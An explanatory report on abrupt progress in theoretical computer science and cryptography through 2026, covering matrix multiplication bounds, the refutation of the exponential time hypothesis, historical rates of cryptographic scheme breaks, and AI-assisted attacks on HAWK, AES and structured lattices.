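Matrix multiplication combines two n × n tables of numbers into a third. Each of the n² entries in the result is a sum of n products, so the standard method takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can be blocks of a larger matrix, so the same method works recursively on the products of blocks. Every doubling of n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, which lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.807.

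The best known upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent fell quickly between 1978 and 1990, when Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a bound of 2.3755. Over the next 36 years, researchers lowered it by only 0.0043, to 2.371177. According to Maier, OpenAI then reported a bound below 2.258 in late September 2026 and one of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October.

The table shows the work for two matrices with a million rows and columns, and how long it would take a machine that performs 10^12 operations a second. It sets all constant factors to 1.

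| Exponent | Origin | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | School method | 10^18 | 11.6 days |
| 2.807 | Strassen, 1969 | 7.0 × 10^16 | 19 hours |
| 2.3755 | Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 179 seconds |
| 2.371177 | Record before OpenAI's results | 1.7 × 10^14 | 169 seconds |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, October 2026 | 3.2 × 10^13 | 32 seconds |
| 2 | Long-standing conjecture | 10^12 | 1 second |

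The size of the jump in years depends heavily on the choice of trend. At the average rate since Strassen's discovery, going from 2.371177 to 2.25 would have taken about 16 years. At the rate since 1990, it would have taken about 1,000. Both figures exceed the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses for a discontinuity, but the jump looks extraordinary only when measured against the trend since 1990.

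In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that refinements of Coppersmith and Winograd's technique could not lower the exponent below about 2.3, which suggested that a different approach was needed. OpenAI's proof started from polynomial multiplication instead. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) turned the proof into an explicit algorithm, which makes it easier to see where the saving comes from.

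Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by several others, P₁, P₂ and so on. Pass multiplies A by differences, each of which is one P minus the next P shifted by one place. Shifting and adding the results cancels everything except the first and last products, and the other products can then be recovered one at a time. A stretch of zeros separates the two surviving products and has room for part of one more product. As a result, c multiplications yield c + 2 useful results. The polynomials being multiplied are slightly longer, which offsets some of the gain, but repeating the trick in many variables makes the remaining gain grow. By Pass's formula, c = 10 brings the exponent close to 2.367, already below the old record, and c = 1,000 brings it close to 2.251.

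No one can achieve the times in the lower half of the table. Strassen's method can save time on large matrices, though it requires extra additions and produces larger rounding errors, but Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of Coppersmith and Winograd's algorithm or its successors. OpenAI's October proof did not construct an algorithm, and according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026) it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass calls the explicit version galactic because its constants are enormous.

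Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, later extended the 9/4 bound to every number system in which division works, and proved that no combination of OpenAI's ingredients could give a better exponent. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no other ingredients can either. As Maier explains, the proof shows that any method with an exponent below 9/4 would allow certain networks to be compressed repeatedly until they were smaller than a proved minimum.

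The lower bound also applies at specific matrix sizes. For every n ≥ 2, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. For matrices with a million rows, that is about 1.6 × 10^13, while earlier results showed only that at least about 2.5 × 10^12 were needed. Nobody will lower the exponent again, but a practical jump is still possible, since Strassen's method needs more than 4,000 times this minimum at that size.

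### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis in 1999. Its original form, as given in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), is that for some constant c > 0, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps times a polynomial in the length of the formula. Refuting the hypothesis therefore meant finding a fast enough algorithm for every c > 0, however small.

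OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, alongside results in harmonic analysis and quantum physics. The company described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, Ryan Williams of MIT led the group for the refutation and recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, and the group prepared a clearer one before publication.

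OpenAI's and Anthropic's algorithms both have an exponent proportional to n × log log n / √(log n), where n is the number of variables, and both count a formula's solutions as well as detecting whether one exists. The fraction shrinks towards zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it does so slowly. It is 0.75 for 2^64 variables and 0.5 for 2^256. The best earlier algorithm for 3-SAT has an exponent of about 0.386n. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the new bound would be better only above about 2^560 variables, far more than the roughly 2^265 atoms in the observable universe.

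The real constants are much worse. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that Anthropic's method overtakes the best older ones at 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, then lowered this to 2^(8.6 × 10^9) by tightening several steps. A usable algorithm would need a new idea, not just more tightening, because Majdoddin also proved that a class of algorithms built in the same way, including Anthropic's, cannot offer any gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm falls outside that class, but its constants are larger still.

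The refutation mattered more to theorists, who had used the hypothesis to prove lower bounds on the running time of other problems, usually by a reduction from 3-SAT. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, put the number of affected lower bounds at hundreds, if not thousands. They showed that many survive almost unchanged under a weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. For 3-SAT, this weaker hypothesis rules out a running time of 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because the exponent in their running time, n × log log n / √(log n), eventually exceeds any such n^c.

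For example, consider finding a route that visits every vertex of a planar network of n vertices exactly once and returns to its start. The exponential time hypothesis implied that the exponent of the running time must grow at least as fast as √n. The weaker hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49, but it cannot separate running times that differ only by logarithmic factors in the exponent. For the problem of finding a clique, a group of mutually connected vertices, in a k × k grid of vertices with one from each row, the old lower bound had an exponent of k log k, while the new one only rules out exponents of the form k^c with c below 1.

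Some lower bounds turned out to be wrong. In Cluster Editing, the task is to add or remove at most k links so that a network splits into separate groups, with every member linked to every other member of its group. For more than a decade, the fastest known method took about 1.62^k steps. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen had conjectured that a subexponential method existed, and other researchers then ruled it out on the assumption that the exponential time hypothesis was true. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives a way to convert any algorithm for 3-SAT into one for Cluster Editing, so the conjecture was right.

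The speed-up does not carry over to every problem. Vertex Cover, which asks for a small set of vertices that touches every link, now has a subexponential algorithm. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that if the chosen vertices must also be connected to one another, the natural translation into 3-SAT uses about n log n variables instead of n. The extra factor of log n more than cancels the saving.

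Stearns and Hunt's hypothesis is also unproved, and it could fail in the same way. An algorithm for 3-SAT with an exponent of n^0.99 would refute it. Brunner and colleagues therefore list still weaker assumptions that could replace it, including one that rules out only quasi-polynomial algorithms.

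## How often are cryptographic schemes broken, and how suddenly?

Cryptanalysts, who look for attacks on cryptographic schemes, succeed far more often than mathematicians settle famous conjectures, and their record is easier to turn into a rate. In December 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published 69 submissions to its competition for post-quantum cryptography. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein found that 33 of the 69, or 48 percent, had been broken by November 2023. He helped to design several of the submissions and has often criticised NIST's process.

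### The 69 submissions of 2017

A scheme counts as broken in this study if a published attack on it clearly takes less computation than searching for an AES-128 key. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is the most widely used cipher, and AES-128 is the version with 128-bit keys. NIST set the difficulty of this search as the minimum security level for the competition and estimated that the search takes 2^143 gates, or elementary logical operations.

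Bernstein applied the test to the smallest version of each scheme that its designers proposed for real use, and ignored later repairs. This makes failures more likely, since a larger version may still be secure. But a scheme counts as unbroken whenever it is unclear how much computation the best attack needs. Kyber, which NIST later chose as a standard, counts as unbroken because estimates for attacking its smallest version range from 2^135 to 2^165 gates, on both sides of the threshold. The true share of weak schemes could be much higher than 48 percent, because some attacks may not have been found yet.

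Bernstein avoided picking a convenient reference class by taking every submission to a prominent competition and comparing only groups that people had selected at the time. One group was the schemes still unbroken when the first round ended in January 2019, and another was the schemes that NIST then chose for the second round. The last row of the table gives the remainder.

| Group | Schemes | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
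|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken after round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, but not chosen | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The 48 schemes that survived the first round give the most useful rate, because by then cryptanalysts had weeded out the submissions with obvious flaws. Cryptanalysts broke 25 percent of the 48 in four and three-quarter years, or about 6 percent a year, which is roughly ten times the rate for famous conjectures. At 6 percent a year, half of the schemes would be broken within about 11 years.

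The rate varied widely, however. For these 12 breaks, Bernstein cites ten papers from 2020 and two from 2022. This gives a hazard rate of about 12 percent a year for 2019 and 2020, and about 2 percent a year from then until November 2023. The lower figure is based on only two breaks, so the true rate for the later period could be from about 0.2 to 7 percent a year.

Only seven separate attacks broke the 12 schemes, and one of them weakened four schemes built on the same kind of error-correcting code. At least three of the 12 were broken because of design mistakes, while the underlying mathematical problems stayed hard. Excluding those three lowers the average to a little over 4 percent a year, which is a better estimate of how often the hard problems themselves are broken.

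In the post-quantum competition, 21 of the 69 submissions, or 30 percent, were broken during the 13 months of round 1. That matches Bernstein's earlier estimate, based on the 15 submissions to the AES competition of the late 1990s, that about a third of new schemes are broken within 12 months. The AES candidates were symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share a secret key, whereas the post-quantum candidates were public-key schemes, which let strangers communicate securely. The match is suggestive, but the AES estimate rests on only about five broken schemes.

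Most of the 33 broken schemes lost nearly all their security. For 20 of them, researchers demonstrated an attack or showed that one would take about as long as ordinary decryption. Attacks on three more would take an estimated 2^35 to 2^43 operations, which a machine performing 2^30 operations a second could finish in under three hours. Attacks on the other ten would take 2^64 to 2^121 operations. But the sample leaves out the mildest cases, because a scheme that loses a few bits of security and stays above the threshold does not count as broken.

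Surprisingly, the schemes NIST chose failed more often than the ones it passed over, though the gap could be due to chance. Bernstein calculates that random selection would do this badly less than one time in a hundred, but he treats every failure as independent. If we count the four related schemes as one, and do the same for LEDAkem and LEDApkc, which fell together, then 6 of NIST's 24 choices failed, compared with 2 of the 20 others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five.

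Bernstein suggests two explanations for the gap, if it is real. NIST may have favoured fast schemes, and fast schemes may be less secure. Or cryptanalysts may have concentrated on the schemes that NIST chose, in which case some of the others are also weak but nobody has looked hard enough to find out. The 6 percent rate has the same limitation, because it measures how often people find attacks, which depends on how hard they look. KINDI, one of the 18 schemes that NIST passed over and nobody had broken by 2023, is a small example of limited scrutiny. A paper that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* reports that AI models found an error in KINDI's published security proof. The error had apparently gone unnoticed for years, although finding it did not amount to an attack on the scheme.

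### SIKE and Rainbow

Both schemes broken in 2022 had reached the late rounds of the competition. The table compares them with HAWK, a signature scheme entered in a later NIST competition and weakened by an AI model in 2026.

| Scheme | First published | Fell | Clearest earlier warning | Cost of attacking the smallest version meant for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIKE | 2011 | July 2022 | Attacks on variants, from 2017 | About an hour on one processor core |
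| Rainbow | 2005 | February 2022 | A partial attack in 2020 | 53 hours on a laptop |
| HAWK | 2022 | July 2026 | A possible route to an attack, in 2025 | 2^108 gates, down from 2^150 |

SIKE lets two people, Alice and Bob, agree on a secret key over a public channel. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) explains it as a walk through a huge network whose points are elliptic curves. Alice and Bob start from the same curve, and each takes a secret walk and publishes the curve where it ends. Each then repeats their secret walk from the other's endpoint, and both arrive at the same place, which gives them their key. An eavesdropper sees the endpoints but not the routes. Alice and Bob must also publish some extra information about their walks so that the two fit together.

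That extra information was the weak point. After failing to extend the method to another type of cryptography, Thomas Decru realised that the same approach might work as an attack. He and Wouter Castryck then came across a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani that relates elliptic curves to more complicated objects called abelian surfaces. They combined Alice's starting curve and published curve into one of these surfaces, and used Kani's theorem and the extra information to recover Alice's walk step by step. Castryck said that once they saw the connection, the attack took "one or two days".

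The theorem was 14 years older than the scheme, so SIKE's design had been open to this attack from the beginning. Finding the attack required knowing both subjects and thinking to combine them. Kristin Lauter had helped to develop this branch of cryptography and had also worked on abelian surfaces, but she told Quanta Magazine that she had not thought of using them for an attack.

NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of the competition on 5 July 2022, and the attack became public on 30 July. *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), a post to NIST's mailing list, gives the running times on a single core. The attack broke the smallest version in about 62 minutes and the largest, meant to be as hard to break as AES with a 256-bit key, in 20 hours and 37 minutes. On a machine that performs 2^30 operations a second, 62 minutes is about 2^42 operations, so the smallest version lost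 roughly 100 bits of security in a day. Others soon made the attack faster, and by 2023 researchers could break the largest version in 11 seconds.

Larger keys could not make the scheme secure, because the work the improved attacks require grows only polynomially with key size. David Jao, SIKE's co-inventor, suggested on the mailing list that a random starting curve might block the attack, but warned that this needed more analysis. Eleven days later Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, pointed to a new two-page paper that claimed to break the modified scheme too.

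There had been warnings about the extra information. In 2017 Christophe Petit used it to attack variants of the scheme in which one walk was much longer than the other, and in 2021 he and six colleagues extended these attacks. Neither attack worked on the versions submitted to NIST. Böck (2022), in *The end of SIDH and SIKE*, notes that some cryptographers had also worried that this branch of the subject was too little studied, and that this caution had kept SIKE out of any significant real-world system. The warnings were about the right part of the scheme, but for five years they were equally consistent with a weakness confined to unusual variants, and they did not indicate that the full scheme would be broken in a single step.

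A second pair of researchers, Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale, independently found an attack and published it within two weeks of the first. Two breaks in the same summer, after 11 years without any, suggest that earlier work on variants had brought several people close to finding an attack.

Rainbow, a digital signature scheme that Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed in 2005, lost some of its security before it was broken. It builds on an older scheme called unbalanced oil and vinegar (UOV). In both schemes, signing means solving a system of quadratic equations in many variables. Random equations of this kind are very hard to solve, but the signer builds a hidden pattern into the equations that makes them easy to solve. Rainbow arranges the equations in layers, which allows smaller keys and signatures but adds to the pattern.

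In July 2020 NIST named Rainbow as one of three finalists for signatures. That October Ward Beullens published attacks that cut the work of recovering a key by 17 bits for the smallest version from the second round, and by more for the larger ones. In February 2022 Beullens broke that smallest version, recovering a secret key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. The larger versions also lost security, but breaking them remained impractical. Larger keys could have repaired Rainbow, but it would then have had little advantage over UOV.

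The partial attack on Rainbow came 16 months before the complete one and lowered the security of Rainbow itself, not just of a variant. This was a much stronger warning than anyone had for SIKE, although Rainbow was six years older.

### HAWK

HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its designers start with a highly structured lattice and hide it with a secret transformation (Universiteit Leiden, 2026). To recover the key, an attacker must work out how two lattices that look different are the same shape, which is called the lattice isomorphism problem. The scheme was attractive because it was fast, had signatures of only 555 bytes and needed only whole-number arithmetic.

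On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a scheme less than four years old. NIST had reviewed HAWK over two rounds and moved it into the third on 14 May (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly helped with project management.

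The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before, and it roughly halves the size of the lattice problem an attacker has to solve. This lowered the work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version the designers had published as a challenge for cryptanalysts, to 2^38 operations. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic's program recovers a HAWK-256 key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 cores. For the versions meant for use, the estimated work falls from 2^150 to 2^108 gates for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024. They lose 42 and 106 bits of security, or 28 and 37 percent.

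Nobody can carry out 2^108 operations, so HAWK-512 remains safe in practice. But it is broken by Bernstein's definition, because the estimated number of gates needed to break it has dropped from just above the 2^143 needed for an AES-128 key search to well below that. HAWK and SIKE would each count as one broken scheme, but SIKE's largest version was broken in less than a day, while breaking HAWK's largest version still requires 2^182 gates. Doubling HAWK's key size would restore the lost security, because the attack is still exponential. HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July anyway, saying that this and other simple repairs would make it uncompetitive.

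The clearest warning came 14 months earlier, when van Gent and Pulles (2025) published a proof in *HAWK* that a suitable symmetry would permit an attack. They wrote at the time that the scheme's security was unaffected. According to Universiteit Leiden, van Gent now believes only one modest step was missing. In *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green similarly describes the attack as a more thorough application of well-known tools, without fundamentally new mathematics.

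NIST also had doubts. It said that HAWK and another candidate, SQIsign, depended on "relatively novel security assumptions", according to a post in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a discussion on its mailing list. In its report on the second round, NIST asked for more analysis of HAWK's underlying problem in particular.

Another apparent warning turned out to be false. On 25 June 2026, four researchers conjectured that an attacker could recover HAWK's keys in polynomial time, which would have been far worse than what Anthropic found. Their argument relied on four unproved assumptions. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes a test of the idea, done with the help of AI models. A crucial step worked in 17 of 2,467 trials on a tiny version of the problem, and in none of 51 trials when the size doubled. For the attack to run in polynomial time, that step would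 have to keep working reasonably often as the size grew, and Saarinen concluded that the attack is not polynomial. The claim failed in July, about three weeks before a more modest one succeeded.

HAWK's fall would not have been surprising even at the rate of earlier years. NIST had nine candidates in the third round. If each had a 6 percent chance of falling in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one that year would be about 42 percent. The real chance is somewhat lower, because several of the nine are related to UOV and could fall together. The attack on HAWK was remarkable for how little time and expertise it required.

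### MD5, SHA-1 and AES

Some schemes weaken over many years, which gives their users time to replace them. Hash functions are the best-known example. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits that serves as its fingerprint. It is secure for digital signatures only if nobody can find a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint. If the fingerprint has n bits, trying files at random produces a collision after about 2^(n/2) attempts.

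Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992. Its fingerprints are 128 bits long, so it was supposed to provide 64 bits of security against collisions. Researchers found a weakness in its core component in 1993, and Hans Dobbertin found collisions in that component in 1996. Cryptographers warned then that the same techniques would probably lead to collisions in the full function. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced the first full collisions in 2004, in about an hour on a large computer.

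The final step in breaking MD5 was therefore sudden, but it came eight years after a specific public warning. Many users had still not moved away from MD5. In 2008 researchers used collisions to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any website, and by 2010 the Flame spyware was using MD5 collisions in real attacks. Flame's collisions relied on an unpublished method, so whoever developed it had probably made progress in secret, and dating breaks by publication can therefore place them too late.

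SHA-1 declined more gradually. NIST published it in 1995 with 160-bit fingerprints, and hence 80 bits of security against collisions. In 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that would take about 2^69 operations, too many for anyone to run at the time. Methods then improved and computers became cheaper, and in 2017 a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced a collision with about 2^63 operations. SHA-1 had lost 17 bits of security in 22 years, 11 of them to the 2005 attack. Users had 12 years between the first theoretical attack and the first collision, and by then the main web browsers had largely stopped accepting certificates that relied on SHA-1.

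The full AES won NIST's competition in 2000 and became a standard in 2001. It has barely weakened since, although it is one of the most heavily studied ciphers in the world. The best-known general attack on AES-128, published in 2011, takes about 2^126 operations instead of the 2^128 needed to try every key.

Cryptanalysts usually test their attacks on weakened versions of AES. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten similar rounds, and an attack on fewer rounds shows how much safety margin is left. Anthropic announced an attack on seven rounds along with the one on HAWK. Claude Mythos Preview found a way to remove a step that made the attacker try 256 possibilities. The change adds some work elsewhere, and other improvements offset part of that, so the attack is between 200 and 800 times faster than the previous best, a gain of about 8 to 10 bits.

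The attack is still impractical. It takes about 2^89 operations, and the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. Encrypting that many at 2^30 a second would take about a million billion years. Since nobody can run the full attack, Anthropic measured its parts and calculated the total. The model produced the main idea after about three days, but two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

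The number of rounds an attack covers is more informative than the gain in speed. Cryptanalysts first reached seven rounds of AES-128 in 2000, and the new attack also covers seven. About 25 years of work has made attacks on those seven rounds much faster but has not extended them to the cipher's last three. SIKE had no comparable measure of its remaining security margin, and the attack that broke it worked on every version at once.

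### Do structure and youth predict failure?

One explanation for these differences is algebraic structure, the mathematical regularity that designers use to make schemes small and fast. Green argues that designers of symmetric ciphers such as AES can make them messy, which leaves attackers little structure to exploit. A public-key scheme cannot be entirely messy, because it needs a problem that is easy for the owner of the secret key and hard for everyone else. Cryptographers know of only a handful of mathematical objects that provide this, and relatively few people have studied them in depth.

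Comparisons between related schemes suggest that extra structure or published information can make a scheme easier to break. UOV is still a candidate in NIST's signature competition, but Rainbow and LUOV, two modified versions of UOV designed to save space, have been broken. SIKE was broken because of the extra information it published, while its relatives CSIDH and SQIsign, which do not publish that information, survived. HAWK's weakness was a symmetry that came with its unusually regular lattice.

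Structured lattices are the main counterexample to the idea that structure makes a scheme fail early. NIST chose 28 schemes for the second round, 12 of them lattice-based, and all but one of those 12 used extra structure to shrink the keys. None of the 12 had been broken by November 2023, compared with 10 of the other 16. Part of the difference may come from Bernstein's rule of counting unclear cases as unbroken, since how much computation lattice attacks need is especially uncertain and improved attacks appeared every year from 2018 to 2023. The count also predates the papers on lattices from late 2026. Still, if structure alone predicted failure, at least a few of these structured schemes should have been among the first to break.

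Structure is also hard to measure before an attack reveals which part of it matters. Thomas Prest, a cryptographer at the company PQShield, told Quanta Magazine that an object can look patternless from one perspective and have an exploitable pattern from another. A fair test would be to label schemes as more or less structured in advance, then wait to see which are broken. NIST's current competition offers a small test of this kind, because MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA all modify UOV to make its keys smaller and can be compared with UOV, which is also in the competition.

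The evidence that newer schemes are more likely to be broken is stronger, at least for the first few years. In the post-quantum competition, 30 percent of the schemes were broken within 13 months, then about 12 percent a year for two years, and then about 2 percent a year. As with conjectures, the easier cases are solved first, and the remaining ones are harder. Some of the decline may also have occurred because researchers lost interest in the schemes that NIST had dropped.

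Once a scheme has survived its early years, its age is much less reassuring. SIKE's design had been public for 11 years when it was broken, MD5's for 12 and Rainbow's for 17. If the yearly chance of a break is 2 percent, a scheme past its early years has about an 18 percent chance of being broken in the next ten. At 6 percent a year, the chance is about 45 percent.

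## What is publicly known about the cryptographic weaknesses AI models found in late 2026?

News reports in late 2026 often confused three separate developments in cryptography. In September, two engineers set new records for factoring large numbers. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some lattice problems. On 2 December, the US government announced that AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in cryptography already in use.

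| | Factoring records | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | 3 and 19 September | 30 November | 2 December |
| What they concern | RSA numbers of 862 and 896 bits | Some structured lattice problems | Some cryptography in use, not named |
| Method | Old method on faster hardware | New and published | Withheld |
| Needs a quantum computer | No | Yes | Not stated |
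| Practical effect | None on the keys in normal use | None on current standards | No "immediate and widespread threat", according to the US government |

Much of the confusion came from a rumour. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), Scott Aaronson wrote in late November that he was "virtually certain" Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" relevant to codebreaking. Elon Musk and others spread the post, and it turned into a claim that AI had found a fast way to factor large numbers. Some people then expected Anthropic's lattice paper to break RSA, the encryption scheme that relies on factoring being hard. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* that the paper does not break RSA.

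### The factoring records

An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor the product can read messages encrypted with the key. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of such products as a challenge. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI startup Cognition, factored the 260-digit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. The previous record was RSA-250, factored in February 2020 (Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with the help of Claude. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives both factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

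Lu joked that the method was pencil and paper. A day later, Hall guessed in *What's the tech behind the record-breaking RSA-260 crack?* that Lu had tested random primes one at a time, but there are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits, far too many to test. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous monitoring site, attributes both records to the general number field sieve, the standard method since the 1990s. The sieve collects a huge number of small relations and combines them into two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number being factored. The difference between the two numbers often shares a factor with N. Many processors can collect relations at the same time, so the method benefits from graphics processors (GPUs).

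For RSA-896, Claude helped adapt existing factoring software to GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which means roughly 1,100 GPUs ran at once.

The new records are not a discontinuity by the measure AI Impacts uses, which requires a jump of at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Between December 2009 and February 2020 the record rose from 768 to 829 bits, about 6 bits a year. At that rate the next 67 bits would have taken about 11 years. They took 6.6, so the new records came four to five years early. Measured against the faster trend since 1999, when the record was 512 bits, they came about two years late.

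The records were an engineering gain, not a collapse in the difficulty of factoring, and they are still very far from the 2,048-bit keys that many websites use. By the usual formula for the sieve's running time, factoring RSA-2048 would take about 3.5 × 10^10 times as much work as factoring RSA-896. That would be about 10^12 GPU-years, or a thousand years on a billion GPUs.

### The lattice papers

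Anthropic's lattice papers, by contrast, contain new mathematics. They concern the kind of problem that underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards. ML-KEM, which NIST developed from Kyber, lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

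Both standards depend on a problem called learning with errors. Someone picks a secret list of numbers and publishes many equations about it. Each equation multiplies the secret numbers by known random coefficients, sums the results with a small random error, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Anyone could find the secret by elimination, as in school algebra, if there were no errors, but each step of elimination enlarges the errors until they hide the answer.

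In the unstructured version, every coefficient is an independent random number, so the public key has to contain a very large table. The structured version builds the table from blocks. Each block's n rows are shifted copies of one row with some signs changed, so the key has to contain only one row per block. The number n is called the degree, and the number of blocks across the table is called the rank, k. The smallest public key takes up 9,616 bytes in FrodoKEM, the best-known unstructured scheme, and 800 bytes in ML-KEM, which is structured.

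The most practical earlier attacks treated a structured lattice like any other. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. For a fixed rank and some versions of the problem, it runs in quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)), where O(log n) means at most some constant times log n. Earlier attacks took exponential time, or slightly less after researchers applied OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis to structured lattices.

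Anthropic shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers that assesses reported breaks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why such a large theoretical jump has no practical effect on the standards.

One reason is the size of the hidden constants. At n = 256, the degree that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, the bare formula n^(log n) gives only 2^64 operations, but the real exponent also contains constants and a factor that grows with the rank. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it needs, and found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. The real exponent is therefore more than 15 times as large as the one the bare formula gives. The best older attacks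 on the smallest version of Kyber need an estimated 2^135 to 2^165 gates and no quantum computer, so Anthropic's attack is galactic, meaning that it is faster only at sizes too large to be used in practice.

The other reason is that the attack's advantage appears as the degree increases, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing the rank. FN-DSA, a related signature scheme, uses degrees of 512 and 1,024, which are also far too small for the attack.

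The lattice algorithm moves a problem into a much faster class but removes no bits of security from any scheme in use. The attack on HAWK, by contrast, removed 42 bits of security from a version meant for use but still took exponential time. The lattice algorithm therefore arguably belongs on a list of collapsed problems, but not on a list of broken schemes.

The result also bears on whether algebraic structure makes schemes fail. Structured lattice schemes had been the main counterexample, and this attack alone would not count as breaking them. But it shows that their structure can help an attacker in principle, which cryptographers had suspected but had not been able to show for these problems.

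The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi called the result "very significant", and Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT said it would not threaten today's encryption, according to Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*. CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future but does not know whether they will make any practical system easier to break. To match the older attacks on ML-KEM's smallest version, an improved attack would have to lower the exponent in the amount of computation it needs by at least 835.

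Past cases don't settle how likely that is. The 2013 quasi-polynomial method for discrete logarithms soon made some schemes unsafe, while the new algorithms for 3-SAT remain useless in practice. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards.

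Confidence in unstructured lattices rose for two reasons. Anthropic proved other results that strengthen the theoretical case for schemes built on them. It also reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on mainstream lattice schemes, structured or unstructured. CIRG calls this "meaningful evidence" for the security of unstructured schemes.

A failed search is usually weak evidence, because the searchers may not have been good enough or may not have tried hard. Here the same research produced a major result on structured lattices, so the searchers were clearly capable of finding something. But Anthropic's failure would be easier to interpret if outsiders knew how much effort went into each problem. CIRG asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems they couldn't break and how much work they put into each, which is the same information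 about exposure required to estimate a base rate.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's national cyber director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with the companies, the agencies assessed that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

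In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare". At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers, and some early reports connected the warning to them. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI clarified in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses are unrelated to those papers.

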